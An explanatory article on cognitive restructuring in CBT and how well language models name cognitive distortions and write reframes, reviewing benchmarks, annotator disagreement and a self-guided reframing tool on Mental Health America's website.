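# Can language models safely help people reframe unhelpful thoughts without leading therapy?

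## What is cognitive restructuring, and which parts of it could a language model do?

Cognitive restructuring is a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured and usually short talking treatment for depression, anxiety and related conditions. A person notices an unhelpful thought, checks it against the facts and writes a more balanced thought to replace it, called a reframe. The American psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed it as part of a treatment for depression, and therapists now also use it for anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder and psychosis. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) teaches it to the public as a self-help exercise under the slogan "catch it, check it, change it".

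A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and it replies to a user by predicting one word after another. Developers adapt it to a particular task by giving it written instructions and examples (the prompt) or by training it further. Restructuring is done almost entirely in words, so it seems like something a language model could do. How much of it a model could do depends on what else happens when a therapist does it.

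Beck started from the idea that events upset people through automatic thoughts, which are quick interpretations that people rarely stop to examine. These thoughts and the feelings they produce then shape behaviour, often in a way that makes the thoughts look truer. For example, someone whose friend has not answered a message might think "she is sick of me", feel hurt and keep away from her. The two then see less of each other, which the person takes as proof. The NHS's *Reframing unhelpful thoughts* describes such loops as vicious cycles, and restructuring tries to break them by changing the thought.

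Automatic thoughts come from more general rules, or assumptions. Young and Beck (1980) give "I can't live without love" as a typical example in *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual*. Patients can often readily report their automatic thoughts, but most people are unaware of the underlying rules.

Therapists call the errors that recur in automatic thoughts cognitive distortions. Catastrophising means expecting the worst outcome. Black-and-white thinking means seeing things as wholly good or wholly bad. Other distortions include discounting whatever went well and blaming oneself alone for whatever went badly. RNOH's *Unhelpful thinking styles*, a hospital booklet for patients, begins with mind reading, which means assuming that one knows what someone else is thinking, as in "She is sick of me." Naming the distortion helps the person see where to look for evidence, but it doesn't show that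 the thought is false.

### A worked thought record

People usually learn cognitive restructuring by filling in a form called a thought record. The NHS's *Thought record* has seven prompts. The example below follows them and adds ratings from 0 to 100 for the strength of each belief and feeling, so the person can see whether the ratings change.

| Prompt | What the person writes |
|---|---|
| Situation | On Tuesday I messaged Ruth about the weekend. It is Thursday evening and she hasn't answered. |
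| Feelings | Hurt (75), anxious (60). |
| Unhelpful thought | "She is sick of me." Belief: 80. |
| Evidence for | She has opened the message. She ended our last phone call after ten minutes. |
| Evidence against | The weekend was her idea. She ended the call because her son had a fever. In March she took five days to answer, then rang to apologise. She has written nothing in our group chat since Monday either. |
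| Reframe | "I don't know why she hasn't answered. She goes quiet when things are hard at home, and the weekend was her idea. If something is wrong between us, I can ask." Belief: 70. |
| Result | "She is sick of me": 30. Hurt (35), anxious (30). I'll ring her tomorrow. |

The reframe goes only as far as the evidence, so it doesn't include a claim that Ruth is fond of the person. Belief in the old thought falls to 30 rather than zero because Ruth may be annoyed. Young and Beck insist that a therapist should stay neutral about a patient's belief while the two of them test it, since "in some instances, the patient will be correct". If Ruth really had tired of the friendship, an honest record would show it, and it would then be useful to decide what to do.

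Nearly everything that changed the rating came from the person's own memory. A program given only the words "my friend hasn't answered, she is sick of me" could sensibly suggest that Ruth is busy, but it would have no information about what happened in March.

Filling in the form also takes some skill. *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical patient who gives "I've always felt this way" as evidence for the thought "I'm unlovable". This restates a feeling, so it belongs in another row. In the example, a language model identifies the mistake and asks the patient for facts that would stand up in court.

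### Guided discovery

CBT training discourages therapists from dictating the reframe. The preferred method is guided discovery, also called Socratic questioning, in which the therapist asks a series of questions and the patient arrives at the conclusion. Young and Beck favor this method because, in their observation, patients adopt a new view more readily when they reach it themselves than when a therapist argues for it.

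Young and Beck's manual illustrates the method with a woman on a diet who has eaten one piece of candy and concludes that she has no self-control. The therapist asks what she bases that on, and whether she ate candy every day. She remembers that she walked past it in the shop all week. When asked to compare the times she resisted with the times she gave in, she puts the ratio at about 100 to 1, and by then she no longer believes that she is completely weak. Young and Beck contrast this with a therapist who behaves like a high-pressure salesman. When a student says "I think I'm just stupid", this therapist answers that the student did well until last year, is depressed, and is probably exaggerating. The therapist may be right, but the student has worked nothing out and meets each point with a new objection.

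The same restraint applies earlier, when therapist and patient are still looking for the automatic thought. Young and Beck warn against "clairvoyance", which means offering a thought the patient hasn't mentioned. One of their patients wants to run away whenever he enters a bowling alley and can't say why. When the therapist asks him to close his eyes and picture walking in, he realizes he is thinking that everyone will laugh at how badly he plays. In the contrasting version, the therapist guesses that he dislikes bowling alone, he half agrees, and the conversation turns to a problem he doesn't have. If other methods have failed, Young and Beck allow the therapist to offer several possible thoughts for the patient to choose from.

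Writing a reframe is a different task for a language model from asking the questions that lead someone to it. In 2024, Stade and colleagues judged that a model could already produce an alternative belief in the style of CBT, but they considered it an open question whether a model could carry out the turn-by-turn questioning that would be expected to change someone's mind.

### The rest of a therapist's job

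Before restructuring begins, the therapist assesses the client's symptoms and history, along with anything that could make a standard exercise unsuitable or unsafe, such as suicidal thoughts, drug use or physical illness. From this the therapist builds a case formulation, a working account of how the client's beliefs, situations and behaviour keep the problem going. Young and Beck compare a therapist without one to a detective with plenty of clues and no solution. They describe a man who cried after every argument with his girlfriend, though no particular automatic thought could be found. A series of questions eventually revealed that he took any argument to mean the end of the relationship. A well-written reframe of one quarrel would not have changed that belief, and the sender of the unanswered message may hold a similar one.

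The formulation guides the choices that follow. Therapist and patient open each session by agreeing on an agenda of one or two problems, and suicidal wishes are one factor in deciding what comes first. The therapist then picks a technique, which may well not be restructuring. For severely depressed patients, Young and Beck expect behavioural goals, such as getting through a planned day, to be more useful than strictly cognitive goals. Near the end, the therapist sets homework to fit the problem, and they review it at the start of the next session. Throughout, the therapist watches for signs that the patient is agreeing out of politeness or getting worse.

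Experts judge how well someone does all this by listening to a full session and scoring it on the Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021). The scale has 11 items, each scored from 0 (poor) to 6 (excellent), for a maximum of 66. Six items cover general skills: agenda, feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration and pacing. The other five cover guided discovery, focus on key thoughts and behaviours, strategy for change, application of techniques, and homework. A therapist who relies mainly on debate, persuasion or lecturing scores 0 on guided discovery, even if the reframe is good.

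Clinical trials of CBT conventionally treat a total score of 40 on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale as the mark of competence. In *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, trained raters all scored the same 15 sessions. Their intraclass correlation was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they agreed on whether a session reached 40 in 93 per cent of cases. The scale therefore separates competent from incompetent sessions fairly well, but a gap of a few points between two sessions means little. A newer version, the *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale-Revised* (Miller, 2022), scores items from 0 to 3, and its totals are not comparable with the old ones.

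The CTRS also has gaps that matter when the therapist is a program. Raters score skill and are instructed to disregard whether the patient changed. None of the 11 items is devoted to handling risk. Young and Beck also concede that the quality of a formulation is hard to judge from one session, although they think it is among the most important things about a therapist in the long run. Beck Institute's *Work Sample Guide for Certification* (2022) fills this last gap by requiring a written account of the client's case as well as a recording.

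### How much of CBT's effect comes from restructuring

If Beck's theory is right that people get better because their thoughts change, a treatment without cognitive restructuring should work less well. Jacobson, Dobson and colleagues (1996) tested this in *A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression* by randomly assigning 150 outpatients with major depression to one of three treatments. The first was behavioural activation alone, in which patients plan and carry out activities that bring pleasure or a sense of achievement. The second added training in how to change automatic thoughts. The third was the complete therapy, which also included work on deeper beliefs.

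Jacobson and colleagues found no evidence that the complete therapy did better, either at the end of treatment or six months later. Four experienced cognitive therapists delivered all three treatments. They favoured the complete therapy, so their bias can't explain the result. Activation alone also changed negative thinking as much as the complete therapy did, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. In a later paper, Jacobson and colleagues added that activation had also done as well at preventing relapse over two years.

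*Efficacy and moderators of cognitive therapy versus behavioural activation* points out that the trial was too small to detect modest differences. No group received restructuring without activation, so the trial could test what restructuring adds to activation but not what it does alone. Rehm (2009) argued in *Looking at the components of treatment for depression* that the results do not establish activation as the essential ingredient. But the central comparison has held up. In *Cost and Outcome of Behavioural Activation versus Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Depression*, Richards, Ekers and colleagues (2016) reported a much larger trial designed to test whether activation is worse than CBT, and found that it was not.

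The best figures for restructuring on its own come from *Cognitive restructuring, behavioral activation and cognitive behavioral therapy* (2021), a network meta-analysis of 45 trials of face-to-face individual therapy for adult depression, with 3,382 participants. A network meta-analysis combines trials so that treatments can be compared even where few studies tested them directly against each other. The effects below are in standard deviations of depression severity, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

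| Treatment | Advantage over usual care | Advantage over a waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Restructuring alone | 0.57 (0.08 to 1.07) | 1.20 (0.69 to 1.70) |
| Activation alone | 0.52 (0.34 to 0.71) | 1.15 (0.90 to 1.40) |
| Full CBT | 0.44 (0.28 to 0.60) | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.26) |

The three treatments appear to have similar effects, but compared with usual care, the interval for restructuring is about three times as wide as that for full CBT. The true effect of restructuring could be close to nothing or very large. We can learn almost nothing from the data about how many patients tolerated restructuring alone, because the risk ratio against usual care was 1.01 with an interval from 0.04 to 22.81.

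Other evidence is mixed. *Efficacy and moderators* cites a study of internet-based CBT, the fixed online courses that people take alone or with brief support, in which activation contributed to the benefit and the cognitive component did not. Of these comparisons, this is probably the closest to what software does. *The effects of cognitive behavior therapy for adult depression on dysfunctional thinking*, another meta-analysis, found that CBT does change unhelpful thoughts, though not significantly more than other therapies or medication do. However, *Components and Delivery Formats of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* found restructuring to be the only component with consistent gains across fatigue, physical function and depression at the last follow-up, a median of 48 weeks. Chronic fatigue is a different condition, so the result counts for less here, but it is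 a reason not to dismiss the technique.

For depression, a course of restructuring with a therapist probably helps, but nobody has shown that it adds much to behavioral activation. "Restructuring alone" in these trials still meant face-to-face treatment from a therapist, so we can't assume the figure of 0.57 applies to a program that rewrites one sentence.

Not everyone learns the skill, even with a therapist. *Cognitive-behavioural therapy skill acquisition* followed young people through a trial of CBT and found that 40 per cent began with weak restructuring skills and did not improve (their average score was 18.2 before treatment and 18.5 after). The 16 per cent who started with the strongest skills improved from 30.0 to 41.7. A tool that relies on its users to do the restructuring may mostly help people who are already good at it.

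### Four roles for a language model

Stade and colleagues sort the uses of language models in therapy by level of autonomy, as is done with self-driving cars. An assistive model does small, concrete jobs for a therapist. A collaborative model drafts much of the treatment, which the therapist checks and changes. A fully autonomous model assesses the patient, chooses a treatment and delivers it without a clinician's oversight. Stade and colleagues expect models to manage concrete, standardised work before Socratic questioning. Their scheme has no obvious place for someone who uses a reframing website and has no therapist, though people commonly encounter these tools that way. Dividing the uses into four roles covers them better.

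| Role | What the model does with the unanswered message | Who decides everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated task | Names the distortion in "she is sick of me", or writes one reframe | Whoever set the task; there may be no client |
| Self-guided exercise | Takes the person through a fixed thought record and offers suggestions | The designer, who fixed the steps, and the person, who is alone |
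| Helper inside treatment led by a person | Comments on the record between sessions, or summarises it for the therapist | The therapist, who also answers for risk |
| Leader of treatment | Decides whether the message is worth working on, chooses the technique, follows up next week and watches for danger | The model |

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Therapists?*, Hodson and Williamson (2024) tested models on isolated tasks and opposed letting them lead CBT.

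A role that requires more skill from the model doesn't necessarily get more supervision. Guiding someone through a self-help exercise takes far less skill than running a therapy session, but if the person types that life isn't worth living, no therapist will read it. A model that assists a therapist may take on a harder task, such as judging whether a week of records shows progress, and do it more safely if the therapist checks its work. Stade and colleagues worry that busy therapists won't check, especially if employers give them more patients because they have the software.

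Leading treatment includes everything described above, from assessment to homework. Stade and colleagues have doubts about a model doing this, particularly formulating complicated cases, handling present and past suicidality, repairing a strained relationship with the client, and deciding to end treatment. Some developers now give a model a store of CBT texts to consult during conversations. The texts can describe techniques, but they don't explain why a particular client reads silence as rejection, so the model would still have to learn that by asking.

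## How well do models recognise distorted thoughts and rewrite them?

Naming a distortion and writing a reframe are the easiest parts of restructuring to test, because a test needs only written thoughts and a person to mark the answers. In June 2023, Hodson and Williamson of Warwick Medical School ran such a test on OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini). They based it on the "catch it, check it, change it" exercise, and two NHS CBT therapists marked the results.

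In the first stage, the researchers gave each model the names of ten distortions and asked for a two-sentence story illustrating each. A therapist then tried to identify the distortion in each story. This is an unusual version of "catch it", which for a patient means noticing one's own thought. In the second stage, each therapist wrote ten thoughts as a patient might phrase them, and the model had to name the distortion in each. In the third, the model rewrote the thoughts to overcome the distortion, and the therapist judged the result. The two therapists wrote separate lists, so each model had 20 tasks per stage.

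| Stage | Bard, therapist 1 | Bard, therapist 2 | Bard, total | ChatGPT-4, therapist 1 | ChatGPT-4, therapist 2 | ChatGPT-4, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrate a distortion | 7 | 6 | 13/20 | 8 | 5 | 13/20 |
| Name the distortion | 7 | 3 | 10/20 | 7 | 8 | 15/20 |
| Reframe the thought | 10 | 9 | 19/20 | 10 | 6 | 16/20 |
| All stages | 24 | 18 | 42/60 | 25 | 19 | 44/60 |

Both models did best at reframing. Many of their mistakes were marginal. Bard often used names that weren't on the list of ten but plausibly described the thoughts. The therapists also had trouble with the names. When they labelled the models' stories, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If ten labels are equally common, a kappa of 0.44 means that two people pick the same one about half the time.

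At the reframing stage, the second therapist noted several cases in which a model had "missed the point". The new thought was better than the old one but did not reflect an understanding of the distortion. For the unanswered message, "I have other friends who care about me" would be kinder than "she is sick of me" but would not address the mind reading. It is unclear how the therapists scored reframes like this. Hodson and Williamson said the criterion was whether the new thought addressed the distortion, but their results count the reframes that a therapist considered improvements. If the therapists applied the looser standard, the scores of 16 and 19 out of 20 somewhat overstate how well the models addressed the distortions.

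### How far 20 tasks can go

A score from 20 tasks is a rough estimate of how often a model would succeed on many more. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 58 to 92 per cent for ChatGPT-4, which scored 16, and about 76 to 99 per cent for Bard, which scored 19, so the two overlap a good deal. Even if both models had the same true success rate of 87.5 per cent, the average of their two scores, their scores would differ by at least three in nearly a quarter of such tests. The first therapist gave both models 10 out of 10, so the whole gap comes from the other therapist's ratings. We therefore can't tell from this study which model was better at reframing.

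The evidence for a difference between reframing and naming is a little stronger. Across all the models, the therapists accepted 35 of 40 reframes and 25 of 40 names. But naming was the stricter task, because the therapist had one name in mind, while a thought has many acceptable reframes. No person attempted the same tasks, so we don't know what a therapist's own reframes would have scored.

In Hodson and Williamson's study, two therapists in 2023 found most of the models' rewritten thoughts acceptable. The original thoughts came from the therapists, and each had a known distortion. Hodson and Williamson concluded that models should not yet lead CBT, which may well be good advice, and suggested that therapists could advise patients to collect ideas for reframes from a model between sessions. The study did not test either recommendation, because no model was used in a conversation or with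 a patient.

*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, 2025) reverses the main result of Hodson and Williamson's Warwick study. It cites the study for the claim that models did well at catching and identifying unhelpful thoughts but showed "limited performance on restructuring" them. In fact, the models scored higher on restructuring than on catching and identifying. The remark about missing the point may have led to the mistake, which occurs in a summary of earlier research and doesn't affect Scholich's own comparison of chatbots with 17 therapists.

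### How reframing became a language task

Researchers need many thoughts paired with good reframes to train a model to reframe, or to test it on more than 20 thoughts. Records of real therapy are private, so Maddela, Ung and colleagues (2023) paid online workers to invent these pairs for *Training Models to Generate, Recognize, and Reframe Unhelpful Thoughts*. Most of the team worked at Meta, and their modest aim was to give people learning CBT more examples to practise on.

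The PatternReframe dataset contains 9,688 thoughts and 26,507 reframes. Each worker received a persona (a few invented facts about a person) and one of ten distortions, and wrote a thought to fit both. Five other workers marked which distortions they saw in it. Up to three workers then rewrote the thought without the distortion, and five more checked the rewrites, keeping those that a majority found valid.

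Many of the reframes are sensible, but lay workers wrote and checked them, and their lack of clinical training shows in some. In one example, a person auditions for a surf team, notices the coach avoiding them and concludes that the coach dislikes their skills. The reframe is "I'm sure the coach always tries to appear neutral during try-outs." This belief is more comfortable, but it is still a confident guess about what the coach is thinking. A therapist would probably prefer "I don't know why the coach avoided me." A model trained on such examples may learn to replace a gloomy assumption with a cheerful one. Maddela and colleagues had a clinical psychologist spot-check the data and found it generally sound, but they asked for further validation and warned against using it without professional supervision.

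They then tested several models on 100 thoughts, with nine people rating each reframe. Every model removed the distortion in more than 70 per cent of cases. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, did best, although it had seen only one worked example while the others had trained on the dataset. Its results were very close to those of the human workers. One of the weaker models, given the thought that a bad date means being single forever, returned it unchanged.

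The same experiment also showed that automatic scores can disagree with people's ratings. These scores often measure how many words and phrases a model's reframe shares with a human one. On one such measure, BLEU, GPT-3.5 scored 51.5 and the other three models scored about 70, even though people rated GPT-3.5 highest. This isn't very surprising, since a good reframe can use none of the words that a particular worker chose.

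GPT-3.5 was much worse at recognising distortions than at removing them. When Maddela and colleagues changed the order of the examples in its prompt, 40 per cent of its labels changed. It also had difficulty telling distorted thoughts from ordinary ones, which would matter in a tool for the public because people type in both. A smaller model trained on the dataset did better on both counts.

### What people want from a reframe

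A reframe has to remove the distortion and also be something the person can believe and use. Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2023) tried to work out what that requires in *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction*. With clinicians' help, they listed seven qualities a reframe can have. They also recruited 15 mental health practitioners and clinical psychology students to write 600 reframes, and built a system that found the five cases in this collection most similar to a new one and gave them to GPT-3 as examples.

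They then put the system on the website of Mental Health America, a large American charity, where 2,067 visitors described a situation and a negative thought. In one experiment, visitors chose between reframes that differed in one quality. In another, they saw one reframe and rated it from 1 to 5. The table illustrates the seven qualities using the unanswered message and gives the main differences. The percentages show how often visitors chose a reframe high in the quality compared with one low in it. The ratings compare reframes in the top and bottom quarters for each quality, except the first, where they compare reframes with and without it.

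| Quality | What it might look like | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the distortion | "I can't know what she thinks until I ask." | More helpful (3.39 against 3.19) |
| Rational | "She has taken days to answer before." | More relatable (3.91 against 3.53) |
| Positive | "She'll ring tonight and we'll have a wonderful weekend." | Less popular (29.6% against 38.3%) |
| Empathic | "Anyone would feel hurt by two days of silence." | More popular (39.7% against 25.5%) |
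| Actionable | "I can ring her tomorrow." | More helpful (3.41 against 3.20) and more memorable (3.67 against 3.40) |
| Specific | "One late reply about the weekend doesn't end a friendship." | More popular (39.2% against 27.4%), more helpful (3.42 against 3.12) and more memorable (3.70 against 3.48) |
| Readable | Short, plain words | Visitors preferred a middling level to very simple or very complex text |

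The result for positivity fits CBT's teaching that a reframe should go no further than the evidence. Practitioners' helpfulness ratings fit it too. They gave a model built simply to make text more positive 2.40 out of 5, compared with 4.11 for the new system's reframes and 3.98 for those of GPT-3 with randomly chosen examples.

The differences in visitors' ratings are small, mostly two or three tenths of a point. Software measured the reframes' qualities, and its scores matched practitioners' judgements only moderately well. For rationality the correlation was 0.45, so a reframe the software scored as more rational would not always seem so to a practitioner. Visitors might also choose a reframe because it is soothing. Sharma, Rushton and colleagues state that they did not assess clinical outcomes.

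Still, specificity helped on three of the measures, and a model can only be specific about details the person has given. This is a reason for designers to have people describe the situation as well as the thought, as they would on a paper thought record.

### Why scores for naming distortions stay low

Larger tests have confirmed that models are worse at naming distortions than at showing textbook knowledge of CBT. *CBT-BENCH* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests models at three levels. The first has 220 multiple-choice questions like those in CBT exams. At the second, the model has to identify distortions and core beliefs in a written account. Core beliefs are the deep convictions about oneself, such as "I am unlovable", that underlie automatic thoughts. At the third, the model replies to something a client has said.

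The table shows six models' results on the first two levels. Except for the exam questions, the scores are F1 scores, which fall when a model misses a correct label or adds a wrong one. The maximum is 100.

| Task | Lowest and highest model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (per cent correct) | 75.9 to 95.0 | 90.7 |
| Distortions, ten types | 40.1 to 45.3 | 49.1 |
| Core beliefs, three broad types | 72.5 to 82.5 | 77.6 |
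| Core beliefs, 19 specific types | 44.8 to 58.2 | 54.6 |

Models do struggle with distortions and specific core beliefs, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, but so do experts. Zhang and colleagues marked two new experts' answers against the labels of an earlier group. On distortions, the experts scored 49 and the best model, Mistral-7B, scored 45. On core beliefs, the best models beat the experts. Llama-3.1-405B, which came top in the exam, scored 43.3 on distortions, below Mistral-7B, which has roughly a sixtieth as many parameters. If the labels were reliable, one would expect the stronger model to do better, as it did in the exam.

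For the third level, Zhang and colleagues took 156 exercises from a book used to train CBT therapists. An expert compared each model's reply with the book's answer, without knowing which was which, on a scale from −2 (the book's answer is much better) to +2 (the model's reply is much better). Llama-3.1-405B averaged −0.01, a smaller Llama −0.22 and GPT-4o −0.32. Zhang and colleagues write that all three lagged well behind humans, but an average of −0.01 is a tie. One expert did most of the rating, so the small differences between scores are weak evidence. According to the comments, which are more informative than the scores, GPT-4o tended to correct clients and use CBT jargon, so a model that does well in the exam can still give a poor reply.

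In one exercise, a frustrated client had planned to talk to new people at an event but only said "hello" to one person. Llama-3.1-405B responded with a question about what had held the client back and suggested smaller steps for next time. The book's answer was that going at all was significant progress. Both replies are reasonable CBT, but the book's also reframes the situation, and it starts from what the client did rather than what went wrong.

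### Does more reasoning help?

From late 2024, developers released models that work through a problem at length before answering. CBT involves weighing evidence, so these models might do better at it. Qi, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does "Reasoning" with Large Language Models Improve Recognizing, Generating and Reframing Unhelpful Thoughts?* using 1,000 thoughts from PatternReframe, about 100 for each distortion.

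The reasoning models named the distortion correctly less often than GPT-4o, which had no special training in reasoning. GPT-4o was right in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 56 per cent for OpenAI's o1, 55 per cent for o3-mini and 53 per cent for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Instructing the older GPT-3.5 to think step by step made no clear difference to its score of about 42 per cent.

In an outlying result, Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 42.5 to 95.6 per cent with a method called Diagnosis of Thought. The model first separates facts from interpretations, then reasons for and against the thought, and finally summarises the beliefs behind it. They take this as evidence that a suitable method of reasoning can outperform a more advanced model.

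There are good reasons to doubt the figure, and it would be unwise to rely on it until somebody repeats the result. The workers who labelled PatternReframe agreed with one another only weakly (0.355 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa), so a model that matches the official label 96 per cent of the time agrees with it far better than the workers agreed among themselves. Earlier tests of Diagnosis of Thought on other data produced far lower scores. The method also brought GPT-3.5's wording much closer to the workers' when the task was to invent an unhelpful thought, for which a method of diagnosis has no obvious use. One possible explanation is that the prompt contained a clue to the answer. Readers can't check this because the paper's appendix prints only the plain prompts.

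The study provides less evidence about reframing than its title suggests, because Qi and colleagues scored the reframes only by their similarity to the workers' text. This kind of measure had ranked GPT-3.5 last when people ranked it first. By this measure, o1 did worst of all the models. No person rated the reframes, so o1's may have been poor, or good but worded differently.

### When experts disagree about the label

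When researchers score how accurately a model labels distortions, they assume that somebody knows the right answer. Suppose two equally good experts give the same label to 60 per cent of thoughts. A model that copied the second expert perfectly would score only 60 per cent against the first. If it scored 90 per cent, it would have learned the first expert's habits without necessarily understanding distortions any better. Human agreement is therefore a practical ceiling on accuracy, and scores above it need an explanation.

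In some cases, models seem to detect distorted thoughts about as well as people agree on them. *A Survey of Cognitive Distortion Detection and Classification in NLP* (Sage, Keppens and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reviews 38 studies from two decades. It describes one in which people deciding whether a text contained any distortion agreed with one another at an F1 of 0.63, while a trained model reached 0.62. A better model could hardly improve on that score without better labels.

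Part of the trouble is that researchers use different lists of distortions and different names for them, so "all-or-nothing thinking" in one study is "polarised thinking" in another. Some treat jumping to conclusions as one distortion, and others split it into mind reading and fortune telling. The categories also overlap. "She'll never speak to me again" could be fortune telling, catastrophising or overgeneralisation, and the distinction would matter little to a therapist. Sage and colleagues planned to compare results across studies in tables but gave up because the studies differed in too many ways. They recommend that researchers all use the ten categories popularised by the psychiatrist David Burns.

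Some teams avoid disagreement between annotators by keeping only the examples on which they all agree. Sage and colleagues point out that this removes the borderline cases, which are probably the most typical of real life. A model tested on the remaining examples will perform better than it would in use.

Another way round the problem is to have a model label the messages. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) used a public set of 2,530 messages that people had written to therapists. The two original annotators had agreed on only 33.7 per cent of the messages that both had labelled. GPT-4's labels were much more consistent, with a kappa of 0.78 between its five runs. Smaller models also learned more easily from GPT-4's labels than from the human ones.

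A model can be consistently wrong. In one message, a mother reports that her five-year-old daughter hears voices. Given the same instructions, GPT-4 found personalisation (blaming oneself too much) in all five runs, while GPT-4o found no distortion in any of its five, so at least one model was consistently wrong. Smaller models may learn GPT-4's labels more easily just because GPT-4 applies them consistently.

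Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts asked three psychology experts to compare GPT-4's labels with the original annotators' labels on 101 messages where the two disagreed. The experts didn't know which source each label came from. Their preferences split almost evenly between the two sources, and their agreement with one another, measured by kappa, was 0.20. One expert rejected both labels in 45 per cent of cases.

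A lot of this is because many of the messages describe events and feelings without stating a thought. In one, a young woman in Bangladesh writes that her husband has abused her physically and mentally for four years, and that she is always being told she is good for nothing. The original annotators labelled this overgeneralisation, while GPT-4 labelled it emotional reasoning and all-or-nothing thinking. "No distortion" was also an option, and judging by the message it seems the better one, because she is reporting what other people do and say to her. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts note that a therapist would ask about her thoughts before naming any distortion.

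This suggests that single messages are often the wrong thing to test. Sage and colleagues cite a study of therapy messages in which giving a model the earlier conversation raised its F1 modestly, from 0.68 to 0.73.

For someone filling in a thought record, the exact label matters less than benchmark scores suggest. Whether a tool labels "she is sick of me" as mind reading or jumping to conclusions, the next step is to look for evidence. Finding a distortion in an accurate account of abuse is a much more serious error than confusing two similar labels, but an average score gives both the same weight.

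### Newer models and newer tests

The models in these tests date from 2022 to early 2025, and later ones are much more capable in general, so scores such as Bard's 10 out of 20 are out of date. But the ceiling on scores for labelling distortions comes from the people who do the marking, so a better model won't raise it.

Two papers from 2026 try to make the task clearer. The prompts in *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026) have a model sort a person's text into triggers, automatic thoughts, emotions and behaviours before it replies. This could help with messages like the one from Bangladesh, since the model must first find a thought to work on. The instructions in *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) call for a single label, for the distortion that most affects the person's emotions, and a grade of its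 strength. A single label is simpler to score but loses information, since the experts behind CBT-BENCH found an average of 2.5 distortions in each account. The second paper's marking scheme, unlike older tests, sensibly gives a model the lowest mark if it ignores signs of risk and carries on debating the thought.

Researchers have also begun to use models to judge reframes, which doesn't require a single correct answer. In *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), three people scored 1,000 reframes from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including whether the reframe reduced catastrophising and whether it encouraged constructive coping. Llama-3.3-70B scored the same reframes, and its ranking correlated with the average human ranking at 0.946, where 1 would be an identical order. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.901 and a much smaller model 0.834. The sample deliberately ranged from bad reframes to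 good ones, which made them easier to rank than if all had been fairly decent.

A model can agree with experts about which reply is better and still score replies too generously. In *Mind Companion* (2026), a panel made up almost entirely of licensed therapists and psychiatrists compared replies from a system built on GPT-5.2 with those of a human therapist. The experts gave the system 5.30 for overall quality and the therapist 3.52. A model judging the same replies also scored the system higher than the therapist, but gave it 6.65, close to the maximum. A developer can therefore use a model to choose between two versions of a tool, but the model's scores aren't proof of quality. The gap between the experts' scores for the system and the therapist is large, but it comes from only ten pairs of replies, which were turns in a therapy conversation rather than reframes.

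A human or machine judge of this kind has only the text, so it can assess whether "she is probably busy" is calm and coherent, but not whether it is true.

The evidence on reframing is mostly favourable. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) reports that earlier evaluations by users and therapists showed models can produce high-quality reframes. It also cites research in which models' reframes reduced negative emotion more than human-written ones did. Far fewer studies follow people long enough to see an effect on treatment. *It's Not Only Attention We Need* (Bucher, Egger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies of language models in mental health care. Most had tested whether the technology worked, and only a few had looked at its effect on patients.

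## Do people feel better when a model helps them reframe, and who should write the reframe?

A person can rate a reframe highly even if reading it doesn't make them feel better. In *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction*, Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do feel better. They built a full restructuring exercise around their earlier reframing system and put it on Mental Health America's website. The 15,531 participants were unpaid visitors aged 13 or over who chose to use the tool. They brought their own thoughts, so they probably resemble the people who would use such a tool in practice more closely than paid online workers do.

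### How the tool works

The exercise has five steps and takes about five minutes. The table follows an example from the study, a doctoral student whose research project has failed.

| Step | What the person does | What the program adds |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | Writes "I'll never complete my PhD" | Nothing |
| Situation | Writes "My research project failed" | Nothing yet, but the model uses this later |
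| Emotion | Names it and rates its strength from 1 to 10 (stressed, 9) | Nothing |
| Thinking traps | Picks one or more from a list | Ranks 13 options by likelihood (catastrophising 70 per cent, fortune telling 23, overgeneralising 7), with definitions and examples |
| Reframe | Picks a suggestion or writes a reframe, then edits it | Offers three suggestions, tips for the chosen trap and, on request, more suggestions |

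Thinking traps are another name for cognitive distortions. A version of GPT-3 trained on labelled thoughts ranks them, and it puts the correct one first in 63 per cent of cases. Its mistakes matter less than they would if the tool gave a single answer, because the person sees several possibilities and decides which one fits. One of the 13 options is for negative feelings that aren't traps, such as "I am feeling lonely". Someone who has described a real misfortune can choose that option and avoid a false label.

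GPT-3 suggests reframes as it did in the earlier system. One suggestion for the student includes "I can still complete my PhD if I keep working hard". Another ends "I'm sure I will do better next time", which replaces a gloomy prediction with a cheerful one, as some of the reframes in PatternReframe did. The person sees three suggestions, so they can at least skip a bad one. They can also ask for further suggestions that relate more closely to their situation, that set out next steps or that offer support.

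Two filters check each suggestion before the person sees it. One is Microsoft's commercial filter, which looks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The other is a list of 50 text patterns for phrases such as "want to die", and the program discards any suggestion that matches one. Sharma and colleagues describe both as checks on what the model writes, which leaves open what should happen when the person types such a phrase. The consent form gave crisis numbers and warned that nobody was monitoring the tool.

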